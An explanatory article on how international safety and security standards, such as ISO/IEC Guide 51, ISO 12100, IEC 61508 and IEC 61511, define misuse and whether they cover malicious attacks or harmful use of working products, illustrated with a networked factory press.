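# Safety standards, security standards and the malicious misuse of products

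## What do standards mean by safety, security and misuse?

A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way of making, testing or doing something, for repeated use by many people. Manufacturers use safety standards to keep their products from hurting people through breakdowns, accidents and ordinary human error. They use security standards to protect systems, especially computer systems, against people who try to break into them, damage them or take control of them. Using a product that works perfectly to injure somebody else does not fit comfortably under either kind of standard. Whether a standard deals with such conduct depends a good deal on how its drafters understand words such as "harm", "misuse" and "attack".

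### The organisations and their documents

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is an independent, non-governmental organisation founded in 1946 and funded mainly by sales of its standards. Its members are 173 national standards bodies, according to the World Economic Forum's *International Organization for Standardization (ISO)*. They nominate experts to technical committees, which draft a text and revise it until they reach consensus. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), founded in 1906, does the same for electrical and electronic technology. It brings together more than 170 countries, according to *IEC*, a short profile by the International Commission on Illumination (CIE). The two organisations publish some documents jointly under the label ISO/IEC.

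The European counterparts of ISO and IEC are CEN (the European Committee for Standardization), which cooperates with ISO, and CENELEC (the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization), which cooperates with IEC. Both are private non-profit organisations with members in 34 countries. European standards are voluntary for manufacturers, but according to CEN and CENELEC's *European Standards*, each national member must adopt a new one as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it.

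Some European standards also have a legal effect. The European Commission can request a standard to support a particular law, and this is called a harmonised standard. Once the EU has cited it in its Official Journal, products that follow it are presumed to conform to the law. A manufacturer who doesn't follow the standard must prove that the product meets the law's essential requirements, according to *European standards*, a page by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. CEN and CENELEC report that about thirty percent of European standards support EU directives in this way. A drafter's decision to leave something out of one of these standards can therefore affect what manufacturers do to comply with the law.

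The documents also have different readers. A guide is for the people who write standards. The main guide on safety, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), which engineers know as Guide 51, sets out how any committee should deal with safety, whatever its product. ISO/IEC confirmed it in July 2025, so the 2014 edition is still current.

A basic safety standard contains concepts, principles and requirements that apply to a wide range of products. A group safety standard covers several similar products that concern more than one committee. A product safety standard covers one product, or one family of products, within the scope of a single committee, and it should refer to the basic standard instead of repeating it.

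The choice between a product standard and a general one affects who has to assess the hazards. A committee that writes a product standard can assess the known hazards itself and specify how to deal with them, and manufacturers can then use the standard to show that they comply with regulations. With a general standard such as ISO 12100, on the design of machinery, the manufacturer has to identify the hazards and assess the risks. ISO/IEC call this choice the critical issue for drafters to settle. It also matters for misuse, because a manufacturer who relies on a product standard may never consider a kind of misuse that the committee overlooked.

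Security has a parallel structure, in which a different advisory committee uses IEC's *Security aspects* (2023), or Guide 120, to instruct IEC's drafters and sort the documents into basic, group and product security publications. Parts of such a guide can bind IEC's own committees, but for everyone else IEC's publications are recommendations unless a law or contract gives them more force.

### The vocabulary of safety

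The definitions in Guide 51 build on one another and are easier to follow with an example. A factory press shapes sheet metal by driving a heavy ram down onto it. An operator feeds the metal in through a gate, and a switch on the gate stops the ram whenever the gate is open.

ISO/IEC defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a "potential source of harm", such as the moving ram of the press. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. An engineer assessing the press would ask how often hands come near the ram, how likely the ram is to fall while they are there, and whether the operator could pull back in time.

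These definitions of harm, hazard and risk do not refer to anyone's state of mind. A hand crushed in a press counts as harm whether the cause was a worn valve, a colleague's carelessness or a deliberate attack.

ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". This is a weaker condition than the everyday sense of "safe", which means unable to hurt anybody. ISO/IEC hold that all products contain hazards and that some risk always remains. They advise drafters against using the word "safe" as a label, since buyers may take it for a guarantee, and recommend "protective helmet" over "safety helmet". Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on "the current values of society". Drafters also have to weigh what is technically achievable and what it costs, and they should review the level as technology and knowledge improve.

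Guide 51 defines intended use as use in line with the information that comes with the product or, where there is none, with generally understood patterns of usage. The supplier therefore has much control, through the manual, over what counts as intended. The guide also requires drafters to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour.

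Considering both kinds of use, the designer identifies the likely users and the hazards, estimates the risk from each hazard, and judges whether it is tolerable. If it is not, the designer reduces the risk in a fixed order and assesses it again. Inherently safe design comes first, such as an opening too narrow for a hand. Guards and protective devices come next, such as the gate and its switch, and information for the user comes last. ISO/IEC rank design above guards because experience has shown that even good guards "can fail or be violated", and they rank instructions lowest because users might not follow them.

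Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. On the press, these include the gate switch and the controller that reads it. The first part of IEC 61508, the IEC's general standard on functional safety, has the status of a basic safety publication (IEC, 2010).

### The vocabulary of security

Security standards start from something worth protecting. ISO/IEC 27002 is a catalogue of security measures for organisations, which India adopted without changes as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022). It defines an asset as anything that has value to the organisation. Information and business processes are the primary assets, and hardware, software, networks, sites and staff support them. A threat is a potential cause of an unwanted incident that can harm a system or an organisation.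 A vulnerability is a weakness, in an asset or in a measure that protects it, that a threat can exploit. An attack is an unauthorised attempt, successful or not, to destroy, alter, disable or gain access to an asset, or any attempt to expose it, steal it or use it without authority.

Suppose the manufacturer's technicians can adjust the press remotely over a network connection. The press's control system is an asset, and a password that nobody has changed since delivery is a vulnerability. A dismissed employee with a grudge is a threat in the usual sense, and an attempt by that employee to log in is an attack. The hazard is still the ram. An intruder who wants to injure somebody has to use a hazard that the safety engineer has already listed, which is one reason safety and security engineers cannot entirely ignore each other.

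A "threat" does not always involve malice. In a note to the definition of security in Guide 120, IEC allow that hostile acts or influences may be unintentional. IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), the part of the IEC 62443 series on assessing risk, likewise counts people who unintentionally break security policy as threats. A security assessment can therefore include a technician who deletes the wrong file. Safety standards deal mainly with accidents and security standards mainly with attackers, but the latter also cover some accidents.

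The word "risk" shifts as well. In the 2020 standard it means an expectation of loss, and the assessor states it by asking how likely a given threat is to make use of a given weakness, and what would follow if it did. In Guide 120, IEC keep the definition from the safety side, probability combined with severity, but warn that statistics often cannot supply the probability of a security risk in the way they can for a safety hazard. (Security standards have methods of their own for rating attacks.)

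The standards differ on who decides what risk is tolerable. In Guide 51, the values of society help to set the level. In the industrial security standard, it is the level that an organisation deems acceptable, though the organisation should take legal requirements into account. Leaving the decision to the organisation makes sense if the loss is a day's production, but it is harder to justify if the people who could be hurt are outside the organisation and have no part in the decision.

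### Five kinds of conduct at one press

People can cause harm with the networked press in at least five ways. These differ in whether the person wants to hurt anyone and whether the press still works as its maker intended.

| Conduct | Example | Wish to harm? | Press works as its maker intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | An operator types in the wrong ram speed | No | Yes |
| Shortcut | An operator tapes down the gate switch to clear jams faster | No | No |
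| Knowing misuse without a wish to harm | A supervisor runs metal thicker than the manual allows, to finish a late order | No | Yes, until something gives way |
| Attack on the product | An intruder uses the network connection to raise the ram's force and injure the operator | Yes | No |
| Harmful use of a working product | A worker stamps out parts for illegal guns | Yes | Yes |

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2018), a technical report on cyber security for machine makers, places reasonably foreseeable human error, such as a mistake in adjusting a machine's parameters, under the normal safety risk assessment. Making such a mistake through a computer does not make it a security matter.

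An operator who tapes down the switch deliberately defeats a protection, as an attacker might, but does it to save time rather than to cause harm, and is usually the person most at risk. If someone taped it down to injure workers on the next shift, that would be an attack on the product, although an inspector who found the tape could not tell the two cases apart. The 2018 ISO report does not help here because it excludes the physical bypassing of protective measures from its scope.

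The supervisor with the thick metal leaves every guard in place but decides that the manual is too cautious. This is knowing misuse and may be reckless, but a designer can predict it, as with the tape, from ordinary pressures such as deadlines and cost. The designer can allow for it by strengthening the frame or by preventing the press from running above a certain load.

ISO gives examples of attacks on a product that apply well to the press. The remote access that lets a technician improve a machine's performance also lets a criminal set speeds or forces to dangerous levels, or erase and falsify error messages. These attacks depend on a network connection. ISO regards a machine with no direct or indirect interface to outside IT systems as not vulnerable to IT-security attacks, although someone could still sabotage it by hand.

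A worker who uses a factory press to make gun parts endangers nobody near the machine, but the parts are used to harm people elsewhere. The gate is shut, the switch works and the force is within limits, so a safety inspector would find nothing wrong. The worker has not broken in or altered any settings, so a security auditor who looked only for intruders and altered settings would find nothing wrong either.

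"Malicious misuse" covers both the intruder and the gun-maker, since each acts deliberately and means to cause harm. The term separates them from people who are careless or in a hurry, but it obscures how different the remedies are. A better password, a monitored connection or a check on changed settings may stop the intruder, and restoring the manufacturer's settings ends the danger. These measures do not stop a gun-maker who is authorised to use the press. Controls on who may buy or operate such a machine, supervision of what it produces, a design that cannot produce certain shapes, or the criminal law might.

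Whether someone is using a product to do harm or attacking the product itself can depend on its design. If the manufacturer builds in a lock that prevents the press from stamping gun parts, and the worker has to defeat it first, the same plan becomes an attack on the product, even though it produces the same parts. The standards' use of the word "attack" does not settle the matter, because it includes unauthorised use of an asset. An employer has presumably never authorised the making of illegal guns, so on a literal reading even the worker at a press without the lock is an attacker. However, the standards' other terms suggest a narrower meaning, because they concern protecting the asset, which is unharmed in this case. If someone asks which standards deal with malicious misuse without saying which kind they mean, the answer may therefore be right for one and wrong for the other.

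The distinction also applies to artificial intelligence, where a model that helps someone make a weapon may be working as built, with no intruder or tampering. It is much less clear whether the added ability such a model gives, which specialists call weapons uplift, falls under safety standards, security standards or neither.

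## Do safety standards leave malicious use out?

ISO/IEC Guide 51, the general guide for committees that write safety standards, does not mention malice, attackers or security. None of the 34 documents in its bibliography is a security standard. The guide therefore has no clause that either permits committees to ignore malicious use or requires them to deal with it, and an argument for either choice has to rest on the definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse.

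### Guide 51 and predictable behaviour

The definition covers any unintended use that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour", whatever the person's reasons. This test is fairly easy to meet, because the behaviour only has to be capable of leading to the misuse and need not be common.

On the wording alone, stabbing someone is a reasonably foreseeable misuse of a kitchen knife. Manufacturers intend kitchen knives for food, but everyone knows that a few people will stab somebody with one.

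The two notes to the definition support different readings. In one, ISO/IEC explain that predictable behaviour includes the behaviour of "all types of users", and give the elderly, children and persons with disabilities as examples. These are people who might get hurt because they are frail, inexperienced or unable to handle a product in the usual way. On a narrow reading, the examples suggest what kind of user the drafters had in mind, while on a wide reading, "all types" includes every type of user and the examples do not limit it. The other note records that people who work on consumer safety increasingly use "reasonably foreseeable use" to cover both intended use and foreseeable misuse. That phrase slightly favours the wide reading, because it drops the idea of misuse and depends only on what the supplier could foresee.

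The working clauses are no more restrictive. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Under clause 6.2.3, drafters shall consider foreseeable misuse and apply measures that reduce the risk to a tolerable level. Clause 6.2.4 adds unintended uses that drafters can predict from "the collective experience of the end user population". Under clause 6.2.5, designers should take predictable, known behaviour into account even when suppliers feel that customers are simply using the product wrongly. The procedure in clause 6.1 starts by identifying the likely users and "others affected by the product", which would include a stabbing victim.

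Suppose a committee on kitchen knives accepted that stabbing is predictable. It would have to estimate how often stabbings happen and how severe the injuries are, then compare that risk with what society tolerates. If the risk were too high, the committee would first try to change the design, perhaps by rounding the tip, and would turn to a printed warning last. But it could also conclude that people accept some risk of stabbing in return for knives with points, and leave the knife as it is. It could record that conclusion in the brief history of reasons for decisions that Guide 51 already advises committees to consider keeping. The wide reading would therefore oblige drafters to consider malicious use, but not to make products that nobody could use to kill. Drafters could not skip the question for lack of past cases, because ISO/IEC warn that the absence of an incident history does not necessarily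 imply a low risk.

The wide reading works less well for the networked press of the previous section. The end user population includes the worker who stamps out gun parts and a colleague who sabotages the machine, but hardly a stranger who breaks in through the network connection. If Guide 51 covered malicious use through the word "user", it would cover harmful use by customers and staff more easily than attacks by outsiders, who are the main concern of security standards.

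There is good evidence that the drafters were not thinking about malice at all. The group that wrote the 2014 edition came from ISO's committee on consumer policy and IEC's advisory committee on safety. According to ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Revised Guidance Document* (2014), a notice from the American national standards body, the new edition paid more attention to vulnerable consumers. ISO/IEC's list of the knowledge a committee should assemble includes injury data, recall histories, studies of human behaviour, body measurements and feedback from users, but not crime statistics or people who study attackers. The only concrete example of misuse they give is swallowing bleach.

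The definition also predates most of the worry about cyberattacks on machines. Electropedia's *reasonably foreseeable misuse* (2013), an entry in IEC's online vocabulary, reproduces almost the same words from the 1999 edition of Guide 51. ISO/IEC kept them in 2014. It confirmed the guide without change in November 2019 and confirmed it again in July 2025, after a periodic review that began in October 2024. Guide 51 is therefore not under revision, and as of March 2026 the catalogue listed no successor.

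This long silence could mean that nobody thought malice belonged in Guide 51, or that nobody saw a need to rule it out. The guide's examples and history suggest that it excludes malice, and the drafters probably had that in mind, but the exclusion is not stated in the text.

### ISO 12100 and the operator in a hurry

The general standard for machinery, ISO 12100:2010, applies directly to the press. ISO took Guide 51 into account "as far as practicable" when drafting it, and its definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse is nearly identical to the Guide's, with "designer" in place of "supplier" and without the two notes. Its definition of harm is narrower, covering only physical injury and damage to health, and the standard does not deal with damage to property, domestic animals or the environment. A saboteur who wrecks a press without endangering anybody therefore causes no harm in this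 sense, whatever the motive.

Unlike Guide 51, ISO 12100 contains a proper list of examples. Under the heading of unintended behaviour and foreseeable misuse, ISO give six:

- the operator loses control of the machine, especially a hand-held or mobile one;
- somebody reacts by reflex when the machine malfunctions or an incident occurs;
- somebody fails to concentrate or is careless;
- somebody takes the "line of least resistance" in carrying out a task;
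- somebody gives in to pressure to keep the machine running in all circumstances;
- certain people, such as children or disabled persons, behave in ways of their own.

None of the six items on this list involves an intent to hurt anyone. But two of them, the line of least resistance and the pressure to keep running, involve people who may know they are breaking the rules. The operator who tapes down the gate switch is an example of both. ISO 12100 therefore covers some deliberate acts as well as innocent mistakes.

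A later clause, 5.5.3.6, goes further into deliberate conduct by requiring anyone who estimates a machine's risk to consider whether people will defeat its protective measures and what incentive they have to do so. ISO lists several circumstances that create an incentive: the measure slows production or interferes with something the user would rather do, it is difficult to use, people other than the operator are involved, or the user does not recognise the measure or accept that it suits its purpose. A designer who wants to know whether operators will tape down the gate switch should ask how many minutes they lose to the gate per shift.

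The same clause comes close to a security requirement. ISO points out that programmable systems offer extra ways to defeat a protection if the designer has not properly restricted access to the safety software. The person estimating the risk must find out where safety functions are not separate from the machine's other functions, and how much access someone could gain to them. This matters most when technicians need remote access. The clause attributes bypassing to convenience, because people want to get more out of a machine. But a criminal would use the same connection as an impatient technician, so restricting it to stop the technician would also make it harder for the criminal to get in.

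ISO 12100 also protects people from malice in a way unrelated to access. Designers have to assume that any hazard "will sooner or later lead to harm" if they do nothing about it, whatever sets it off. If the designer of the press can narrow the gap under the ram until no finger fits, an attacker who takes over the controls cannot crush a finger there. Protection that depends on software can fail, because an attacker may be able to change the software.

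ISO 12100 is therefore in much the same position as Guide 51. Its examples suggest that the drafters had ordinary workplaces in mind, but the definition is neutral about motive and no clause excludes malice. ISO has kept a clause on foreseeable misuse in the draft second edition.

### The machinery committee's exclusion

ISO/TR 22100-4, the 2018 technical report on cyber security for machine makers, states the exclusion of malicious use. The report comes from ISO/TC 199, the committee that also prepared ISO 12100.

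In the introduction, ISO uses the term "intentional abuse" for attackers reaching and manipulating a machine's safety controls, and states that such abuse falls outside ISO 12100 and its risk assessment. In clause 5.1, it argues on legal grounds that safety law covers only intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Sabotage or spying, it says, is "de facto a criminal act" outside current safety legislation, so standards that support the legislation leave it out too. In clause 5.2, it adds that attacks and threats from outside do not count as reasonably foreseeable misuse.

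These statements are clear, but their support is weaker than it looks. An annex reproduces passages from the EU's 2006 Machinery Directive as an example of the relevant law. According to one, placing a machine on the market can relate only to its intended purpose or to "a purpose which can reasonably be foreseen". Another requires the manufacturer to consider intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. A third applies the safety requirements to the conditions the manufacturer foresaw and to "foreseeable abnormal situations". None of these passages mentions crime, sabotage or intent. ISO found the exclusion in the law by interpreting the same sort of phrase it was trying to explain.

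Safety assessment can cover criminal conduct. In many countries, an employer who removes the guard from a press to speed up work commits an offence, yet ISO 12100 requires designers to consider the temptation to do this. A saboteur differs from this employer in wanting to cause harm, but neither ISO 12100 nor the quoted passages of the directive use that intent to decide what a safety assessment covers.

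The report's wording also varies. According to its introduction, abuse is outside the scope of ISO 12100, but according to clause 5.2, ISO 12100 "does not explicitly address" attacks. The second wording is accurate but weaker, since a standard can cover something in general terms without addressing it explicitly.

Attacks are foreseeable in the everyday sense, as ISO show a few pages later in a table that rates the relevance of attackers' aims to safety. Stealing know-how has no relevance. Causing economic damage, or creating a hazard for the machine and the people beside it, is "unlikely but possible" as a safety matter. An attack meant to damage infrastructure or people, such as an act of terrorism, is rated "likely". ISO add that plant in critical infrastructure, such as power generation and water supply, faces a much higher risk. So when ISO decline to call attacks reasonably foreseeable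 misuse, they are putting them in a separate category, not denying that they can be foreseen.

The exclusion has less practical effect than the word suggests, because the report still advises manufacturers to consider attacks. It recommends that they carry out the ordinary safety assessment first, then examine the resulting guards and controls for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The remedies follow the familiar order: remove the weakness by design, limit what remains, and inform the user about the rest. For a press, that might mean asking whether it needs a network connection, keeping the safety controls separate from the rest of its IT, and fitting an emergency stop that puts it into a safe state during a severe attack. Manufacturers would therefore consider attacks in a second assessment, for which the report gives guidance but no detailed specifications.

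Neither document covers physical sabotage. The 2018 report leaves out physical bypassing, and ISO 12100 deals with bypassing only as something people do to work faster. If a worker tapes down the gate switch to injure the next shift, ISO classes the act as sabotage, which it places outside safety standards, and its security report gives no guidance on it either. Making the switch hard to tape down still helps protect the next shift, because it hinders the worker whatever the motive.

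The report's exclusion does not cover the gun-maker, because clause 5.1 is about the intentional violation "of a machine" and the gun-maker leaves the machine as it was. The case falls outside ISO 12100 instead because the standard requires designers to protect people exposed to a hazard in or around the machine, and a person shot with the finished gun was never near the press. Somebody attacked with a chainsaw is clearly within reach of the machine's own hazard, so only a reading that limits foreseeable misuse to misuse without malice excludes that victim.

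### The plain wording or the committee's reading?

For a machine designer who wants to know what ISO 12100 requires, the committee's reading deserves more weight than the dictionary. The committee maintains the standard and has stated its reading in several places, and that reading fits the standard's own examples. A manufacturer who never considered hackers in an ISO 12100 assessment could cite the 2018 report in defence.

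But a technical report cannot amend a standard, and this one was written by one committee, about machinery, eight years after the standard it explains. Guide 51 applies to every ISO and IEC committee, and the 2018 report does not prevent a committee on lifts, medical devices or chemical plants from deciding that people will predictably attack its product. Guide 51 itself should therefore be read by its plain wording, which lets drafters include malicious acts that are readily predictable for their product. Several committees have written deliberate acts into their safety standards, though not all in the same way.

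### Functional safety: IEC 61508 and IEC 61511

Clause 7.4.2.3 of IEC 61508-1:2010, the first part of the general standard on functional safety, requires the analyst to determine the equipment's hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including faults, reasonably foreseeable misuse and "malevolent or unauthorised action". The clause uses "shall", which makes it mandatory, so an analyst who ignores attackers does not comply.

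IEC 61508 names malevolent action separately from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which suggests that IEC did not think "misuse" already covered it. Yet the standard treats both as things an analyst can reasonably foresee, which contradicts the idea that malice is by nature unpredictable. The standard follows the approach of Guide 51, so a committee can evidently accept the guide's framework and still cover deliberate attacks.

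*Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, a book chapter that reproduces the relevant clauses, shows why safety standards include malicious acts. Its example is a chemical reactor in which the reaction gives off heat. An intruder could feed in too much of the reacting chemicals and raise the temperature to a hazardous level. An intruder could also make the reactor overheat every day, which would invalidate a risk calculation that assumed it would overheat once a year. Or the intruder could block the signal from the temperature sensors, so that the system that should shut off the inflow and open the vents never reacts. An analysis that considered only worn parts and tired operators would miss the cause of this last failure.

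The 2010 edition requires analysts to look for malevolent action, but only recommends what to do next. If such action is reasonably foreseeable, a security threats analysis "should" follow. If that analysis finds threats, a vulnerability analysis "should" follow to specify security requirements. The scope clause excludes requirements for developing or running security policies and services, and the standard refers analysts to the IEC 62443 series.

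The chapter *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* compares the two standards' clauses with weaknesses at nuclear power plants that the British institute Chatham House recorded in an October 2015 report. It concludes that the standards' measures would not eliminate any of these weaknesses. In the recorded cases, staff charged their phones from USB ports in control rooms, and equipment stayed in service with its factory passwords. In 1992 a contractor doing remote software maintenance infected a plant's control system through a protected connection.

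That verdict is fair to IEC 61508, which requires no specific protective measure. It is less convincing for its sister standard, IEC 61511, and the chapter leaves the detailed comparison to the reader "as an exercise". IEC 61511 requires a security assessment, and a competent one should find a factory password, but no standard can guarantee that the plant will then change it.

IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries and chemical works. These plants have safety instrumented systems, which detect dangerous conditions and act automatically to prevent accidents. Clause 8.2.4 of the 2016 edition requires a security risk assessment of these systems, whether or not anyone has first judged attacks to be foreseeable. The assessment must describe the threats, expressly including intentional attacks on hardware and software, along with their likelihood, their possible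 consequences and the measures taken against them. It must also cover unintended events that result from human error.

Clause 11.2.12 then requires the design to have the necessary resilience against the risks identified in the assessment. Other clauses call for access protection on the interface engineers can use to change the program or switch off an alarm. A worked example in the accompanying guidance adds written approval for access, lockable enclosures, virus checks and a ban on connecting the systems to the internet or telephone lines. The chapter criticises IEC, with some justification, for not explaining who should have access.

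A note in the 2016 edition allows the duty to fall on the company that owns or operates the plant, because it usually has the information needed for the assessment. This departs from the older idea of product safety, in which the supplier deals with safety before delivery. Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast*, made by a consultancy that advises process plants, describes clause 8.2.4 as the point where the standard's scope "widens dramatically". The clause is still in force, as IEC (2026) sells the 2016 edition, with a 2017 amendment, as part of the current series.

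IEC is revising IEC 61508 but changing little on malicious use. A standards catalogue lists the third edition of the first part as still in development, with voting due to close on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association, a British industry group, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The scope of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) keeps the split in the 2010 text, with binding requirements on malevolent action in the hazard and risk analysis and none elsewhere in the series. It refers readers to other documents for security and for coordinating security with safety.

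BSI, the British standards body, put out a draft in the same family for comment. That draft was stronger, calling measures against a foreseeable cyber risk "essential" in all relevant phases of a system's life. The scope statement of the 2026 text does not contain that sentence.

Not every functional safety standard goes even this far. IEC 62061, the standard for safety-related control systems on machinery, leaves out specific security measures and refers to a separate technical report (IEC, 2021). A functional safety specification from the OPC Foundation, an industry body that publishes rules for exchanging data between industrial systems, contains no measures against malicious attacks, and its compliance tests do not cover security. However, the foundation considers adequate protection against such attacks necessary for meaningful use of the specification and calls for a threat and risk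 analysis of the final system, so safety engineers can leave attacks aside only if someone else deals with them.

### Medical devices, cars, interlocks and lifts

Standards for particular products and protective devices can differ widely in how much malicious use they cover, even when they define misuse the same way. ISO 14971, on risk management for medical devices, uses Guide 51's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse, with "manufacturer" in place of "supplier". The 2019 edition has a note that such misuse can be intentional or unintentional. Intentional misuse need not be malicious, as when a well-meaning nurse silences an alarm that keeps going off for no reason. But the note does not exclude malicious misuse, and a manufacturer who can readily predict deliberate harm with a device would struggle to use the note to justify ignoring it.

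Agarwal, who writes about ISO 14971 for the medical device industry, reports that companies do not understand reasonably foreseeable misuse well. What is reasonable or predictable in one market may not be in another, which makes the risk hard to manage for a manufacturer that sells worldwide. Malicious misuse adds to the difficulty because the frequency of tampering or theft also varies from place to place.

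According to Agarwal, many companies fall back on IEC 62366-1, the standard on making medical devices easy to use correctly. The standard defines "abnormal use" as a conscious, intentional departure from normal use that the manufacturer cannot reasonably control any further through the design of the user interface. Its examples include sabotage and reckless use. A deliberate shortcut that a better screen or button would prevent does not qualify, because the manufacturer could still control it through design. A manufacturer can use the standard's process to identify abnormal use, but not to assess or reduce the risks from it. A company that relies on IEC 62366-1 alone to address foreseeable misuse may therefore miss intentional acts that ISO 14971 expects it to consider.

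ISO 21448 does something similar for road vehicles. It deals with harm that occurs although nothing has broken, for example because a driver assistance system misjudges a situation that its designers did not plan for. It covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver relying too much on the assistance, but not cybersecurity threats. It also excludes deliberate acts that clearly violate the intended use, which it calls "feature abuse". Whether an act "clearly" violates the intended use can be hard to judge. A driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel, so that the car detects a hand that isn't there, acts deliberately and against the manual. But the driver wishes nobody harm, and a car maker can easily predict the trick. ISO 12100 would treat the same trick on a factory machine as a user defeating a protective measure because they had an incentive to do so.

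For machinery, ISO 14119 develops that idea in detail. It covers interlocking devices, such as the gate switch on the press, and includes a method for assessing how strongly people will want to defeat them. The designer checks whether each task at the machine would be quicker or easier without the interlock. If so, the better remedy is to change the machine to remove the motive. If that is not possible, the designer can hide the switch or use one that responds only to a coded counterpart, which a strip of tape cannot imitate. The method assumes deliberate conduct, and it works because the motive is so ordinary. It would do little to help a designer anticipate a saboteur, who does not care whether the gate slows production.

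EN 81-71, a European standard for vandal-resistant lifts, is the safety standard that most openly addresses malicious use. People kick lift doors, burn the buttons and jam the mechanism on purpose, in some buildings every week. The standard treats this abuse as a condition the lift has to withstand, like dust or heavy use, and sets requirements according to the level of abuse expected. The standards committee found this damage predictable enough to design for, but vandalism is an easy case because vandals' methods are crude and change little from year to year.

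The table brings the standards together. "Not mentioned" means that the drafters neither include nor exclude the conduct in so many words.

| Standard | Slips | Deliberate shortcuts | Attack on the product | Harmful use of a working product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide 51 (2014) | Covered | Covered if readily predictable | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| ISO 12100 (2010) | Covered | Covered, including the incentive to defeat protections | Not mentioned; the committee later placed it outside | Not mentioned |
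| ISO/TR 22100-4 (2018) | Left to ISO 12100 | Physical bypassing left out | Guidance on IT attacks; none on physical sabotage | Not mentioned |
| IEC 61508-1 (2010) | Covered | Covered as foreseeable misuse or unauthorised action | Covered in the hazard analysis; further steps only recommended | Not mentioned, unless it makes the equipment itself hazardous |
| IEC 61511-1 (2016) | Covered, partly in the security assessment | Partly covered, through controls on access and bypasses | Security assessment and resilient design required | Not mentioned |
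| ISO 14971 (2019) | Covered | Covered; misuse can be intentional | Security risks covered | Not mentioned; arguably covered if readily predictable |
| IEC 62366-1 (2015) | Covered | Covered while the user interface can reasonably control them | Sabotage outside, as abnormal use | Outside if it counts as abnormal use |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Covered | Covered unless they clearly violate the intended use | Cybersecurity threats outside | Outside if it counts as feature abuse |
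| ISO 14119 | Not its main subject | Its main subject, for interlocks | Not treated separately | Not mentioned |
| EN 81-71 | Left to the general lift standards | Left to the general lift standards | Vandalism covered | Not mentioned |

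## Why was malice assigned to security?

Safety engineers have often had explicit instructions to ignore malicious action, according to the code of practice on cyber security and safety from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET). Paul (2015), in *On The Meaning Of Security For Safety (S4S)*, describes this as the tradition of safety engineering and says that the attacks of 11 September 2001 and Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, disrupted it.

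ISO's 2018 report on cyber security for machine makers defends the division. It came out long after the practice had settled, so it is better evidence of how a committee justifies the line than of how the line arose. Near the start, ISO contrasts the two fields in a table, which reads as follows in slightly simpler words. (An integrator is a firm that assembles machines into a production system.)

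| | Safety of machinery | IT security |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Preventing injuries and accidents, protecting health | Availability, integrity and confidentiality |
| Openness about risks | Transparent, or obvious | Not obvious, and not shared with the machine's user |
| Rate of change | Rather static: intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse | A moving target: intentional manipulation and criminal intent |
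| Who reduces the risk, and when | Mainly the manufacturer, when providing the machine for first use | Manufacturer, integrator, user and service provider, at any time in the machine's life |

ISO adds that risk has different elements in the two fields, and concludes that manufacturers must clearly distinguish a safety risk assessment from a security one. That conclusion is about method, and the stronger claim that malice lies outside safety standards altogether rests on a legal argument that is not in the table.

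### Sabotage as a crime

The legal argument is that safety legislation and its supporting standards leave sabotage to others because it is a crime. The idea behind this is sensible, since the state has police, courts and intelligence services that a maker of presses lacks, and it seems unfair to hold the maker responsible for somebody else's crime.

Punishing an offender and preventing an injury are separate tasks. Hijacking was already a crime in 2001, but after that year's attacks airlines still fitted cockpit doors that resist forced entry. In 2015 a suicidal co-pilot used such a door to lock the captain out, then flew an Airbus A320 into the ground. The threat of punishment could hardly deter someone who meant to die. The IET reports that later measures included closer attention to pilots' mental health and a requirement for two crew members on the flight deck at all times.

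Safety law can also cover harm that results from a crime. The IET notes that British safety legislation requires organisations to reduce the risk of harm so far as is reasonably practicable, including harm from security threats. This duty may differ from the rules on placing a machine on the market, which are ISO's subject, but it shows that sabotage does not fall outside safety legislation merely because it is a crime. A particular statute may still exclude sabotage, and a standard written to support that statute can then do the same.

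### Probability and an opponent who chooses

The technical argument for assigning malice to security is stronger. Cuoq (2012) writes in *Security and safety*, a post for the makers of a software analysis tool, that safety engineers work against "a harsh but neutral universe". An attacker, unlike metal fatigue, looks for the part that the designer forgot to strengthen.

The effect shows up clearly in redundancy, one of the safety engineer's main tools. Suppose the press has two separate channels, each able to stop the ram when somebody opens the gate. Each channel fails on 1 demand in 1,000, a demand being an occasion when it has to act. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same demand is

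1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Real channels are seldom fully independent, because they may contain switches from the same faulty batch or sit in the same overheated cabinet. Suppose 2% of each channel's failures have a shared cause that disables both. Shared failures then occur on 0.02 × 1/1,000 of demands, or 2 in 100,000. Adding the small chance of two separate failures gives about 2.1 in 100,000, roughly twenty times the rate for fully independent channels. Engineers can accept this because they can estimate the shared portion from experience and reduce it by using different components.

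Suppose an intruder has an exploit, meaning a working method of using a weakness, that disables both channels. While the exploit is active, both channels fail on every demand, so the second adds no protection. If the exploit is active on 1 demand in 10,000, the overall chance of failure is about 12 in 100,000, and the intruder accounts for more than four fifths of it. A third channel of the same design would hardly improve the figure, which now depends mostly on how often the exploit is active, and testing switches cannot measure that. The intruder may also wait to disable the channels until somebody is reaching under the ram.

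Channels of different designs would help, because the intruder would need two exploits. However, the IET warns that redundancy and diversity may give an attacker more places to attack, and that an attacker may combine several weaknesses to defeat the system's defences one after another.

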